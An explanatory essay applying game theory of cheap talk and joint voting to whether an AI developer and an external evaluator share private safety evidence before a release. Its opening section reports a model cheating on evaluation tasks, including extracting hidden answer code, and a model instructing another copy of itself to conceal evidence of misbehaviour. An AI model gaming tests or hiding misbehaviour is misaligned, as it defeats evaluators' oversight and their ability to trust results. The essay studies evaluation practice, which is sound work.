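# Whether talks between an AI developer and an external evaluator before a release vote convey private safety information

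## The release decision and what each side knows

Developers of the most capable AI models often let an outside organisation test a new model before they release it. Each party then holds evidence about the model's safety that the other lacks, and they communicate through questionnaires, documents and discussions of results. Some of these statements convey what the speaker knows, but others may only push the listener towards a decision the speaker already wants. Economists have theories for telling the two apart. They developed most of them for juries, committees and business partners, but the theories also apply to a release decision if it is described precisely enough.

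In June 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with the cooperation of its developer, OpenAI. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided access to the model, including a version without its usual guardrails and a view of its raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also shared benchmark scores and accounts of incidents inside the company, some of which involved the model instructing another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

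METR used its own suite of software tasks to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the working time of a skilled human) that it completes half the time. The result was hard to interpret because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond the existing best, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR's conclusion therefore depends partly on the quality of the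 information OpenAI gave it. The model went on general release in July, after the US government had cleared it under a voluntary framework, according to the trade outlet Forkast.

Each side knows things the other doesn't. A developer knows how it trained the model, what went wrong during internal use and how well its safeguards have held up. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their own systems and presents outside assessment as a complement to their work, not a replacement. Developers keep much of this knowledge private for reasons that have little to do with hiding risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. But a trade secret can also be evidence about risk, as a person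 familiar with the evaluators' negotiations told Reuters in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access OpenAI agreed to give four evaluators later in 2026 suggests what outsiders have usually lacked. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it included source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with the engineers responsible.

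The evaluator has less private evidence than the developer, and it is of a different kind. The evaluator chooses its own methods, and a developer that has not seen the tests cannot have tuned the model to them. Some evaluators have expertise that developers lack, including in classified fields, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. An evaluator may also have tested the models of several companies. Both sides had private evidence when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) drew on preliminary results from evaluations it had not released, and Anthropic gave it evidence that was not public.

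### A model of the decision

*Communication and Voting with Double-Sided Information* (Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani, 2003) analyses a decision with this structure. In its example, two executives who have just met must decide whether to form an alliance. Each knows something about whether the alliance would be worthwhile, and they differ in how much they worry about forming a bad alliance compared with missing a good one. They can talk before they vote. Economists call such a set-up a game. With a developer and an evaluator in place of the executives, the game runs as follows.

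The AI model is either safe or unsafe, with equal probability. Each side receives one private signal, "safe" or "unsafe", which matches the truth with probability *p*, its accuracy, between one half and one. Given the true state, the two signals are independent. The sides make their statements, then vote simultaneously. Under joint approval, the model is released only if both vote for release, and otherwise it is held.

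The model assumes that the developer and the evaluator must both vote to approve a release, which makes it possible to study how talks affect a shared decision. In practice, evaluators have mostly advised developers, who made the decision themselves.

Both sides want the decision to fit the facts, and neither loses anything when a safe model is released or an unsafe one is held. They differ in how cautious they are, which is measured by a number *q* between 0 and 1. A side loses *q* if an unsafe model is released and 1 − *q* if a safe one is held, so the two errors are equally bad for a side with *q* = 0.5, while a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful hold for a side with *q* = 0.9.

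The voting rule follows from comparing expected costs. Let *b* be a side's probability that the model is safe. If the model goes out, the side loses *q* in the event that it is unsafe, so the expected cost is *q*(1 − *b*). If the model stays in, the side loses 1 − *q* in the event that it was safe after all, and the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*b*. Release is the better choice when

*q*(1 − *b*) < (1 − *q*)*b*.

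The term −*qb* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves *q* < *b*. A side therefore favours release exactly when its probability of "safe" exceeds its caution.

The evaluator need not be the more cautious side, either in the game or in practice, even though the developer loses revenue from every month of delay. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026 that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because of its access to unreleased models and free computing.

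Bayes' rule determines how much a signal should move *b*, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. If *p* = 0.8, a "safe" signal appears 80 per cent of the time when the model is safe and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. It therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by four, while an "unsafe" signal divides them by four. Starting from even odds, one safe signal gives odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, and two give 16 to 1, or 0.94. The table shows these results alongside the choices of a less cautious side and a more cautious one.

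| Evidence in hand | Odds of "safe" | Probability of "safe" | Choice at *q* = 0.4 | Choice at *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe signals | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | release | release |
| One safe signal | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | release | hold |
| One of each | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | release | hold |
| One unsafe signal | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | hold | hold |
| Two unsafe signals | 1 to 16 | 0.06 | hold | hold |

If these two sides could see both signals, they would disagree only when the signals conflicted, which happens 32 per cent of the time at this accuracy. Honest talk between them is difficult only because of these cases, where a truthful report can lead the listener to vote against what the speaker wants.

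The game assumes that the two sides' signals are independent and equally accurate, which makes the real situation look better than it is. METR relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores to interpret its own results, and evidence that overlaps in this way is less informative than two separate signals. If one side's signal copied the other's, two "safe" signals would leave the probability of "safe" at 0.80. Doraszelski and colleagues drop the assumption of equal accuracy in part of their analysis. Evaluators often work in a hurry. NPR reported that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, although a voluntary standard in the field says that twenty or more are often necessary. Suppose the developer's accuracy is 0.9 and the evaluator's is 0.6. Conflicting signals then no longer cancel out, and if the developer's signal is "safe" and the evaluator's is "unsafe",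 the probability of "safe" is 0.86. A better-informed side has more information to share, and the listener is harmed more if that side misleads it.

Under joint approval, a side's vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome, only if the other side votes for release. A sensible voter therefore considers what would be true if its vote were pivotal. Suppose a developer with *q* = 0.4 sees an unsafe signal and faces an evaluator that votes according to its own signal. On its own evidence, the developer puts the probability of "safe" at 0.20 and would rather hold. But its vote matters only when the evaluator votes for release, which means that the evaluator saw a safe signal. The developer can take that signal into account even if the two sides have not talked. With one safe and one unsafe signal, the probability of "safe" is 0.50, and the developer does better to vote for release.

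### What a statement can convey

Cheap talk is the simplest kind of statement to analyse. It binds nobody, and the listener cannot check it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, defines it as a message that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. The speaker can also say the same things whatever the truth is, so a developer with an unsafe signal can say "our tests raised no serious concern" just as easily as a developer with a safe one. Few statements between a real developer and a real evaluator fully fit this description, since a lie that comes out later may damage the speaker's reputation or lead to a lawsuit. However, an answer about internal systems that the evaluator cannot inspect comes close.

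A statement is informative if its content varies with the speaker's private evidence, so that hearing it should change the listener's beliefs. Some statements are more informative than others. Suppose *p* = 0.8, the evaluator has a safe signal, and the developer always reports its own signal truthfully. A report of "safe" then raises the evaluator's belief that the model is safe from 0.80 to 0.94, and a report of "unsafe" lowers it to 0.50. If the developer instead says "safe" whenever its signal is safe and half the time when it is not, the evaluator would hear "safe" 90 per cent of the time about a safe model and 60 per cent of the time about an unsafe one. Hearing "safe" then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.5, which raises the evaluator's belief to 0.86. An evaluator with *q* = 0.9 would therefore vote for release after a truthful report of "safe", but vote to hold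 after the less informative one.

A statement is influential if it changes the listener's vote in at least some cases. An informative statement may not be influential. Suppose the evaluator's caution is 0.97. The developer reports its signal honestly, and the evaluator believes the report and revises its probability of "safe". But the two signals together can raise that probability to at most 0.94, so the evaluator votes hold whatever it hears.

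A developer can truthfully say how it intends to vote without revealing anything about its tests. Suppose its caution is 0.03. Even two unsafe signals leave the probability of "safe" at 0.06, above its threshold, so it votes for release whatever the evidence. It would therefore say "We intend to vote for release" after any test result, and an evaluator with a safe signal who hears this still puts the probability of "safe" at 0.80.

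Such a statement can still change a vote. Suppose the evaluator's caution is 0.9 and it first assumes that the developer will vote according to its signal. A developer vote for release would then imply a second safe signal, so the evaluator would put the probability that the model is safe at 0.94 and vote for release. Once the evaluator learns that the developer will vote for release regardless, that vote no longer implies a second safe signal. The probability is then 0.80, and the evaluator votes to hold. It has learned about the developer's priorities but nothing about the model, so a change of vote after a conversation is weak evidence that the two sides shared safety information.

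### Why talk may convey nothing

Whether a statement is informative depends on how the speaker chooses its words, which depends on how the listener will react. Game theorists handle this circularity with an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. For communication games, the usual version has three requirements, which Wolitzky sets out formally. Every speaker sends the message that serves it best, given how the listener responds. Every listener takes the action that serves it best, given its beliefs. Those beliefs follow from Bayes' rule, applied to what speakers in each situation actually say.

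Cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which statements convey no information. Suppose the developer says "safe" after every test result. The evaluator knows this, so hearing "safe" leaves its odds unchanged, and it does best to ignore the developer and rely on its own signal. The developer then cannot gain by saying anything else, so it may as well keep repeating "safe". The same reasoning applies to whatever the evaluator says in return. Game theorists call this babbling, even when the statements are fluent and detailed. The equilibrium does not depend on bad faith, and it exists even when the two sides are equally cautious and would both be better off if they talked honestly and listened.

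Without talk, private information can affect the outcome only through the votes. In the case Doraszelski and colleagues describe, neither side knows how cautious the other is. A side with very low caution always votes for release, and a side with very high caution always votes to hold, whatever its evidence. Only sides in between vote according to their evidence, so some private information reaches the outcome but much of it does not.

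An uninformative equilibrium need not be the only one. Wolitzky notes that if the speaker and listener want the same thing in every state of the world, there is also an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything. If their interests are directly opposed, no equilibrium improves on the uninformative one. The developer and the evaluator have partly aligned interests, since both want a safe model released and an unsafe one held back, and they disagree only about what to do when they are unsure whether the model is safe.

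Their votes make honesty harder than this common ground would suggest. Doraszelski and colleagues compare a speaker who only advises with one who also votes. An adviser who shares the decision-maker's priorities has every reason to tell the truth, because the decision-maker needs the information to choose well. If the adviser also votes, release requires both sides' approval, and the other side reports its evidence honestly, then the adviser will know both signals before it votes and can block the release if they look bad. It no longer needs the other side to be well informed, only to vote for release whenever the adviser wants release. It can say "safe" to win that vote without risk, because it can still block the release.

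## Talk between sides that know each other's priorities

A side with a veto can overstate a model's safety without risk, but it gains from doing so only if it wants a release that the other side would refuse. Whether it wants such a release depends on how cautious the two sides are. The incentives are easiest to follow if each side knows how cautious the other is. Doraszelski and colleagues do not assume this, but it may be roughly true of a developer and an evaluator that have worked together on several models.

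The three cases below are illustrative calculations that use the payoffs of the two-vote model, an accuracy of 0.8 for each side and invented levels of caution. At this accuracy, both sides receive a "safe" signal 64 per cent of the time when the model is safe and 4 per cent of the time when it is not. Since half of all models are safe, releasing only on two safe signals leads to a wrongful release with probability 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 and a wrongful hold with probability 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. A side's expected loss is *q* times the probability of a wrongful release plus 1 − *q* times the probability of a wrongful hold.

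### Case 1: both sides want two safe signals

Suppose the developer's caution threshold is 0.55 and the evaluator's is 0.8. Two safe signals put the probability of "safe" at 0.94, which is above both thresholds, and one signal of each kind puts it at 0.50, which is below both. The evaluator worries more about a wrongful release, but the two would make the same choice for any pair of signals.

Honest talk is stable here. If a developer with a safe signal reported "unsafe," it would lose releases it wants. A developer with an unsafe signal would rather hold the release even if the evaluator's signal is safe, so a false report of "safe" could only lead to a vote for a release it doesn't want. The same goes for the evaluator.

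The talk doesn't change the decision, however. If the two sides say nothing and each votes according to its own signal, the model is still released only when both signals are safe. The developer's expected loss is 0.092 and the evaluator's is 0.052, with or without the talk. The developer's statement is both informative and influential, since an evaluator with a safe signal switches its vote to hold when it hears "unsafe", but the developer would have voted hold in that case anyway.

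Gitmez (2017), in *Recitation 2 Notes* for a political economy course at MIT, gives the corresponding condition for juries. When conviction requires unanimity, jurors can each vote on their own evidence if the jury would want to convict only when every signal points to guilt. Gitmez calls this condition very demanding, as it would be for twelve jurors. But with two voters and a signal accuracy of 0.8, it requires only that both levels of caution lie between 0.50 and 0.94.

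Talk is more useful when both sides are less cautious. A developer at 0.3 and an evaluator at 0.4 both want a release unless both signals are unsafe. They can't get this by each voting on their own signal, because a single vote to hold blocks the release. Without talking, they do best if one side always approves and the other votes on its own signal, which gives each a loss of 0.10. If they share their signals first, the developer's loss falls to 0.068 and the evaluator's to 0.084. Neither has a reason to lie, since they again agree on whether to release for every combination of signals. *Committee decisions* contains a similar result for larger groups. If the members' preferences and beliefs are close enough, they can vote honestly in a straw poll and then all vote the same way in the real ballot.

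### Case 2: the evaluator can decide on its own evidence

If the developer's caution is 0.3 and the evaluator's is 0.7, the two sides still agree when their signals match. When the signals conflict, the probability of "safe" is 0.50, so the developer wants to release and the evaluator wants to hold.

Suppose the evaluator believed whatever the developer told it, and the developer had an unsafe signal. If the evaluator's signal were also unsafe, it would vote to hold whatever the developer said, because a report of "safe" would raise its probability that the model is safe only to 0.50. The developer's statement therefore matters only if the evaluator's signal is safe. The developer wants a release when there is one signal of each kind, so it says "safe". A developer with a safe signal says the same, so the evaluator learns nothing from the statement and relies on its own test results.

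An evaluator with a safe signal puts the probability of "safe" at 0.80, which is enough for it to approve. The developer votes for release every time, because its vote counts only when the evaluator has also approved. The release therefore depends on the evaluator's evidence alone. The evaluator's signal is wrong 20 per cent of the time, so the probabilities of a wrongful release and a wrongful hold are each 0.10. If both signals were known and the evaluator's preferred rule applied, the probability would be 0.02 for a wrongful release and 0.18 for a wrongful hold.

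Each side's expected loss is 0.10. Under the evaluator's preferred rule, the evaluator's loss would fall to 0.068 and the developer's would rise to 0.132, so the failure of talk helps the developer and hurts the evaluator. In four out of five wrongful releases, the developer had an unsafe signal that would have stopped the release if the evaluator had known about it.

The developer could reveal some information without changing this result. For example, it might choose its words so that one phrase leaves an evaluator who has a safe signal with a probability of 0.85 and another leaves that evaluator with 0.75. The evaluator would vote for release after either phrase, so the developer would have no reason to avoid either. But a developer with either signal would stop using any phrase that moved the evaluator's probability below 0.7.

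### Case 3: the evaluator needs the developer's evidence

Suppose the developer's caution stays at 0.3 but the evaluator's rises to 0.85. One safe signal still gives a 0.80 probability that the model is safe, which is no longer enough for the evaluator to approve. Two safe signals would be enough, so the evaluator now needs to know what the developer found.

The developer's incentives have not changed. If an evaluator with a safe signal approved on hearing "safe", the developer would say it after every test result. The word would then carry no information, so the evaluator's confidence that the model is safe would stay at 0.80 and it would hold. The evaluator therefore never approves, even though both signals are safe 34 per cent of the time and both sides would want a release in those cases. A longer conversation doesn't help, because a developer with an unsafe signal can say anything that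 a developer with a safe one can.

The sides never release a model, so they make no wrongful releases, but they wrongly hold every safe model, which is half of the total. The developer's expected loss is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the evaluator's is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The evaluator is right to discount what the developer says. If it believed the developer, it would approve whenever its own signal was safe, and its expected loss would rise to 0.10.

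| Cautions (developer, evaluator) | Outcome | Wrongful release | Wrongful hold | Developer's loss | Evaluator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: 0.55, 0.8 | Release on two safe signals | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.092 | 0.052 |
| Case 2: 0.3, 0.7 | Release when the evaluator's signal is safe | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Case 2 with both signals known, evaluator's rule | Release on two safe signals | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.132 | 0.068 |
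| Case 3: 0.3, 0.85 | Never release | 0 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.075 |
| Case 3 with both signals known, evaluator's rule | Release on two safe signals | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.132 | 0.044 |

The developer's loss jumps from 0.10 to 0.35 when the evaluator's caution passes 0.80, the point at which the evaluator can no longer approve on its own evidence. If the developer could bind itself to tell the truth, its loss would be 0.132 on either side of that point. It would therefore choose to bind itself only when the evaluator's caution is above 0.80, and in that case it has good reason to offer evidence that the evaluator can check.

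### The evaluator's own statement

The evaluator can report its signal honestly in Case 2, but the report does not affect the decision. If its signal is unsafe, it will vote to hold, which blocks the release whatever the developer believes. If its signal is safe, it will vote for release, as the developer was already going to do.

This depends on the developer voting as if its vote were pivotal. Suppose it instead takes the evaluator's report at face value and votes to hold only when it thinks both signals are unsafe. An evaluator with a safe signal then does better to report "unsafe". The developer will vote for release if its own signal is safe, because it thinks the signals are split, and will vote to hold if its own signal is unsafe, because it thinks both signals are unsafe. The evaluator votes for release, so the model is released only when both signals are safe, which is the rule the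 evaluator wants.

An evaluator may want to exaggerate danger so that a less cautious developer takes the developer's own bad results seriously. A developer that expects this will disregard the report, because the developer's vote decides the outcome only when the evaluator's actual results indicate safety. The evaluator then gains nothing by exaggerating and may as well tell the truth.

### The general argument

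The three cases follow from an argument with six steps:

1. Each side knows how cautious the other is and how accurate its evidence is.
2. Each side's evidence reads either "safe" or "unsafe", and the two signals are equally accurate, so all that matters is how many of them are safe.
3. A statement affects the decision only when the listener's vote depends on it, so the speaker chooses its words for that situation. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2002), in *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, make this a formal requirement: each message must be the speaker's best choice in the event that it changes the outcome.
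4. Under joint approval, a release has to meet the more cautious side's standard. The other side's report matters when the evidence would meet that standard with one more safe signal and fall short without it.
5. If the two sides disagree about any combination of signals, they disagree about the one that falls just short. There the less cautious side has an unsafe signal but wants a release, so it reports "safe".
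6. The more cautious side can work this out, so it does not let the report change its vote.

Honest talk therefore fails if the two sides would choose differently on even one combination of signals, unless no report could affect the decision there. For example, a developer has nothing to lose by telling the truth to an evaluator that will vote to hold the release whatever it hears.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) reaches the corresponding result for juries. Earlier research had suggested that a unanimity rule leads strategic jurors to convict more innocent people than many other rules do. Coughlan let the jurors talk before voting and found that they could vote honestly "under fairly general conditions". *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement) gives the exact condition for committees of three or more members with two possible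 signals. Everyone can report honestly and then vote for what they prefer only if all members agree on the decision for each possible set of signals, or if enough of them to settle the vote favour one decision regardless of the signals. Deimen and colleagues call these cases trivial and describe Coughlan's finding as an impossibility result. Jurors who broadly agree on how much proof they need can easily meet the condition, but it cannot be met in Cases 2 and 3.

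*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* extends the point to a much more general setting. Under unanimity, members can reveal all their information in debate only if it is common knowledge that they always prefer the same alternative. The two sides in Case 1 meet this requirement despite their different levels of caution, because they prefer the same decision for every pair of signals.

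In Doraszelski and colleagues' summary, Austen-Smith's 1990 work found a similar pattern in a series of examples where legislators know one another's preferences. The examples suggest that debate can change the outcome only if those preferences are sufficiently similar.

The test is whether the sides disagree about some combination of signals, so the accuracy of the evidence matters as well as caution. Suppose the developer's accuracy is 0.9 and the evaluator's is 0.6, with the same levels of caution as in Case 3. If the developer's signal is unsafe and the evaluator's is safe, the probability of "safe" is 0.14, so even a developer with a caution of 0.3 wants to hold. If the signals are reversed, the probability is 0.86, just enough for an evaluator with a caution of 0.85 to approve. Both sides now want to follow the developer's evidence whatever the evaluator found, so the developer can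 report honestly, and each side's expected loss is only 0.05.

This agreement is fragile because it holds only if the developer cares enough about a wrongful release to act on its own bad results. With a caution of 0.1, the developer would want to release at 0.14 and would go back to saying "safe" every time.

Deimen and colleagues drop the assumption that evidence comes in only two kinds. In their example, three jurors decide whether a defendant committed a crime that could have happened on Monday or Wednesday. Each juror's signal points to innocence, guilt on Monday or guilt on Wednesday. Two jurors are "doves", who want to convict only if all three signals point to guilt on the same day. The third is a "hawk", who wants to convict if all three signals point to guilt, even on different days.

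Suppose the hawk's signal points to Monday. The hawk's report decides the outcome only if the other two signals both point to Monday or both point to Wednesday. If both point to Wednesday, the hawk would like to say "Wednesday" and get a conviction that the doves would otherwise refuse. But if both point to Monday, the same lie would prevent a conviction that everyone wants. The hawk's own signal makes Monday more likely, so it does best to tell the truth, even though it sometimes disagrees with the doves once all the evidence is known. The example works under both majority rule and unanimity.

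A release decision could have a similar structure. A model might be safe because it lacks a dangerous skill, or because its safeguards stop people from using that skill. A developer that doesn't know which explanation the evaluator's tests support could weaken a good case for release by inventing a result that doesn't fit. That risk discourages lies about why a model is safe, but it would do little in Case 2, where the developer wants a release even when its own signal is unsafe. The developer would still gain by claiming either kind of safe result and hoping it matched the evaluator's tests.

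### Reputation and repeated dealings

So far the two sides have faced a single decision. In practice, a developer usually comes back with another model, and an evaluator that has caught it lying may not believe it again. This could make honesty worthwhile for the developer, and the figures from Case 3 indicate roughly when.

Suppose the same two sides decide on one model after another, and the evaluator believes the developer until it catches a lie, then ignores everything the developer says. A developer with an unsafe signal gains from lying only if the evaluator's signal is safe, which happens 32 per cent of the time. The lie then turns a hold with an expected loss of 0.35 into a release with an expected loss of 0.15, so the average gain from lying is 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.064. If the evaluator finds out, the developer's expected loss on every later model rises by 0.218, from 0.132 to 0.35.

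Let *d* be the probability that the evaluator detects the lie, and let *δ* (between 0 and 1) be the weight that the developer puts on the next decision compared with the present one. Honesty is worthwhile if

0.064 ≤ *d* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × 0.218.

If the evaluator always detects lies, the developer stays honest as long as *δ* is at least 0.23. If it detects one lie in ten, *δ* must be at least 0.75. Reputation can therefore restore honest talk in Case 3 even when lies are hard to detect, if the developer cares enough about later releases.

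The same threat doesn't work in Case 2, because losing the evaluator's trust leaves the developer better off. The developer's expected loss per model is 0.10 if the evaluator no longer believes it, compared with 0.132 if it is honest and the evaluator believes it.

The evaluator would have to threaten something worse, such as voting to hold every future model. Gitmez notes that under unanimity there is always an equilibrium in which every juror votes to acquit regardless of the evidence, though it may not be very realistic. In a release decision, the equivalent is always voting to hold. The developer would then lose 0.35 per model, but the evaluator's own loss would also rise from 0.10 to 0.15. An evaluator that received a safe signal would be tempted to vote for release instead. It may also not want to risk losing access to the developer's models.

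The evaluator cannot easily detect lying if it can observe only how released models turn out. Under honest talk, about 6 per cent of the models released in Case 3 would be unsafe. If the developer lied whenever its signal was unsafe and the evaluator believed it, the figure would be 20 per cent. Neither a single failure nor a clean record therefore proves much. Even if every unsafe model eventually failed, a lying developer would get through ten releases without a failure 11 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for an honest one. The evaluator would learn much more by finding out later what the developer had known at the time, for example from leaked documents or an investigation.

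The calculation also assumes that every release matters equally. Suppose *δ* is 0.9 and the evaluator detects one lie in ten. The developer then gains by lying about any model worth more than about three times as much to it as an ordinary one, so its incentive to be honest is weakest for the most valuable releases. The incentive also disappears if both sides know which decision will be their last. The developer has no reputation to protect at the last decision, so the evaluator ignores what it says. Honesty at the second-to-last decision therefore earns no future trust either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, back to the first.

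A speaker that cares about its reputation may also say whatever makes it look trustworthy. Kartik and Van Weelden, in *Cheap Talk in Elections*, study politicians who want voters to believe they share the voters' preferences. In their model, such politicians pander once in office, and they pander more when voters are less sure of the politicians' preferences. Enough pandering leaves voters worse off. Similarly, a developer that wanted to look careful might report minor problems in great detail, whether or not they bear on the risk, because an evaluator expects a careful company to do so.

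## Talk between sides unsure of each other's priorities

A developer that knows how cautious its evaluator is can work out when its statement will affect the decision, and it says "safe" whenever that suits it. If it doesn't know, saying "safe" might lead to a release it wants or one it would regret. Doraszelski and colleagues showed that this risk keeps some speakers honest. Their game has no equilibrium in which talk conveys all the private evidence, but it always has one in which talk conveys some of it and slightly improves the decision.

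### The game with hidden caution

The payoffs, signals and joint approval rule are the same as in the two-vote model, but each side now knows its own level of caution and not the other's. Both know that the two levels are drawn independently from the same distribution, which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The evaluator may therefore face a developer that would release even if both signals were unsafe, or one that would hold even if both were safe.

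In the simpler version of the game, only one side speaks. It says "release" or "hold", which amounts to a straw vote, and then both sides vote simultaneously. (The paper codes hold and "unsafe" as 1, and release and "safe" as 0.)

Doraszelski and colleagues add two requirements to the usual definition of equilibrium. Neither side may use a strategy if another would always do at least as well and sometimes better. Each side's behaviour must also remain its best choice when each side has a tiny chance of voting for release by accident. This second requirement rules out equilibria that exist only because some statement or vote never has consequences. The distribution of caution must also meet a technical condition, which a wide family of standard distributions satisfies, including the uniform one, in which every level of caution is equally likely.

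The numbers below are illustrative. They come from solving the paper's equations for a uniform distribution and an accuracy of 0.8 on each side, unless the text gives other values.

### Why some speakers tell the truth

Suppose the developer is the speaker, with a caution of 0.25 and an unsafe signal. It wants a release if the evaluator's signal is safe, because the probability of safety is then 0.50. It does not want a release if the evaluator's signal is also unsafe, because the probability is then 0.06.

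An evaluator known to have a caution of 0.85 would change its vote on hearing "release" only if its own signal was safe, so the developer could say "release" without worrying. When the evaluator's caution is unknown, the same message might sway either a cautious evaluator with a safe signal, who wants confirmation before approving, or a lenient one with an unsafe signal, who needs only a little reassurance to ignore it. The developer wants to persuade the cautious evaluator but would regret persuading the lenient one.

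Its own bad result tells it which of them it is more likely to meet. With an unsafe signal in hand, the developer puts the chance that the evaluator's signal is also unsafe at 68 per cent. In equilibrium about 19 per cent of evaluators are open to persuasion after an unsafe signal and about 13.5 per cent after a safe one. The word "release" therefore wins over a lenient evaluator with probability 0.68 × 0.19 = 0.129, and a cautious one with probability 0.32 × 0.135 = 0.043. Averaged over the occasions when the word changes the listener's vote, the probability that the model is safe is

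(0.043 × 0.50 + 0.129 × 0.06) / 0.172 = 0.17.

A developer with a caution of 0.25 finds that too low, so it says "hold", while one with a caution of 0.1 still says "release".

When only the developer speaks, it votes without learning what the evaluator found. It therefore can't use its veto to undo a misleading statement, as it could if the evaluator had honestly announced its own signal.

### What the speaker and the listener do

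Doraszelski and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with informative talk exists and that all such equilibria have the same structure. For each signal, the speaker has one cutoff for its message and a higher one for its vote. Below the lower cutoff it says "release" and votes for release, between the two it says "hold" but votes for release, and above the higher one it says "hold" and votes to hold. For each signal, the listener has a lower cutoff after it hears "hold" than after it hears "release".

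A cutoff *q* that applies after a safe signal determines the corresponding cutoff after an unsafe signal through the function

*k*ₚ(*q*) = *q*(1 − *p*)² / [*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²].

Replacing a safe signal with an unsafe one, with everything else unchanged, divides the odds of "safe" by the square of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 16 when *p* = 0.8. A cutoff of 0.90 after a safe signal corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Dividing those odds by 16 gives about 0.56 to 1, or a cutoff of 0.36 after an unsafe signal.

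With uniform caution the four cutoffs are about 0.17, 0.36, 0.77 and 0.90, and they are the same for the speaker and the listener.

| Caution | Speaker, safe signal | Speaker, unsafe signal | Listener, safe signal | Listener, unsafe signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.17 | says "release", votes release | says "release", votes release | votes release | votes release |
| 0.17 to 0.36 | says "release", votes release | says "hold", votes release | votes release | votes release only after "release" |
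| 0.36 to 0.77 | says "release", votes release | says "hold", votes hold | votes release | votes hold |
| 0.77 to 0.90 | says "hold", votes release | says "hold", votes hold | votes release only after "release" | votes hold |
| Above 0.90 | says "hold", votes hold | says "hold", votes hold | votes hold | votes hold |

Substituting the numbers back confirms that they are consistent. The speaker says "release" with probability 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.65 if the model is safe and 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.29 if it is not. Hearing "release" therefore multiplies the odds of "safe" by about 2.24. A listener with a safe signal starts from odds of 4 to 1 and ends at about 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. This matches the level of caution at which the listener stops approving in the table.

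Speakers with a caution between 0.17 and 0.77, about 60 per cent of all speakers, say what their evidence shows. Those below that range always say "release", and those above it always say "hold". The listener doesn't know which kind of speaker it is hearing, so it discounts whatever the speaker says.

The speaker can sway about a third of listeners, each after only one of its two possible signals. A listener with a caution of 0.8 votes to hold after an unsafe signal, whatever the speaker says. After a safe signal, it wants to approve but isn't quite convinced, so it approves only if the speaker also says "release". A listener with a caution of 0.3 approves after a safe signal, whatever the speaker says, and holds after an unsafe one only if the speaker also says "hold". Doraszelski and colleagues call this a double check, because a listener consults the speaker only when its evidence conflicts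 with its inclination. Moderate listeners, between 0.36 and 0.77, vote on their own signal and ignore the talk. They would like to use the speaker's evidence, but the speaker may be misreporting it, and their own signal is just as accurate.

The speaker's oddest behaviour is to say "hold" and then vote for release, which it does when it has a caution of 0.25 and an unsafe signal. Saying "hold" passes on the warning, but voting to hold would decide the outcome regardless of what the listener knows, so the speaker leaves the final decision to the listener. If the listener still approves after the warning, the probability of "safe" is about 0.36, which is high enough for this speaker to accept release.

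Some cautious speakers go further and say "hold" because they want a release. For example, suppose a speaker has a caution of 0.88 and a safe signal. If it said "release", the listener would approve fairly readily, so its approval would imply a probability of "safe" of only 0.87, and the speaker would have to veto. After "hold", the listener is harder to convince, so its approval implies a probability of 0.90, which is high enough for the speaker to approve as well.

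An outsider comparing words with votes could easily misread a speaker that says "hold" but votes for release. The speaker's signal was unsafe in about 59 per cent of these cases, so the warning was true. In the rest, the signal was safe and the speaker misreported it.

### How much gets through

The statements are quite informative, measured by how much they should change a listener's beliefs. A listener who starts with a 0.50 probability of "safe" should raise it to about 0.69 after hearing "release", compared with 0.80 after seeing the speaker's safe signal directly. Hearing "hold" should lower it to about 0.33, compared with 0.20 after seeing the unsafe signal.

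These messages are much less useful to a listener deciding how to vote. The listener's vote matters only if the speaker votes for release, but a speaker that says "hold" usually votes to hold, which blocks the release anyway. Most of the evidence a warning gives that the model is unsafe comes from those cases. A speaker says "hold" and then votes for release with probability 0.146 when the model is safe and 0.179 when it isn't, so this combination barely distinguishes the two. A listener with a safe signal that hears "hold" and takes this into account lowers its probability that the model is safe only from 0.80 to 0.77.

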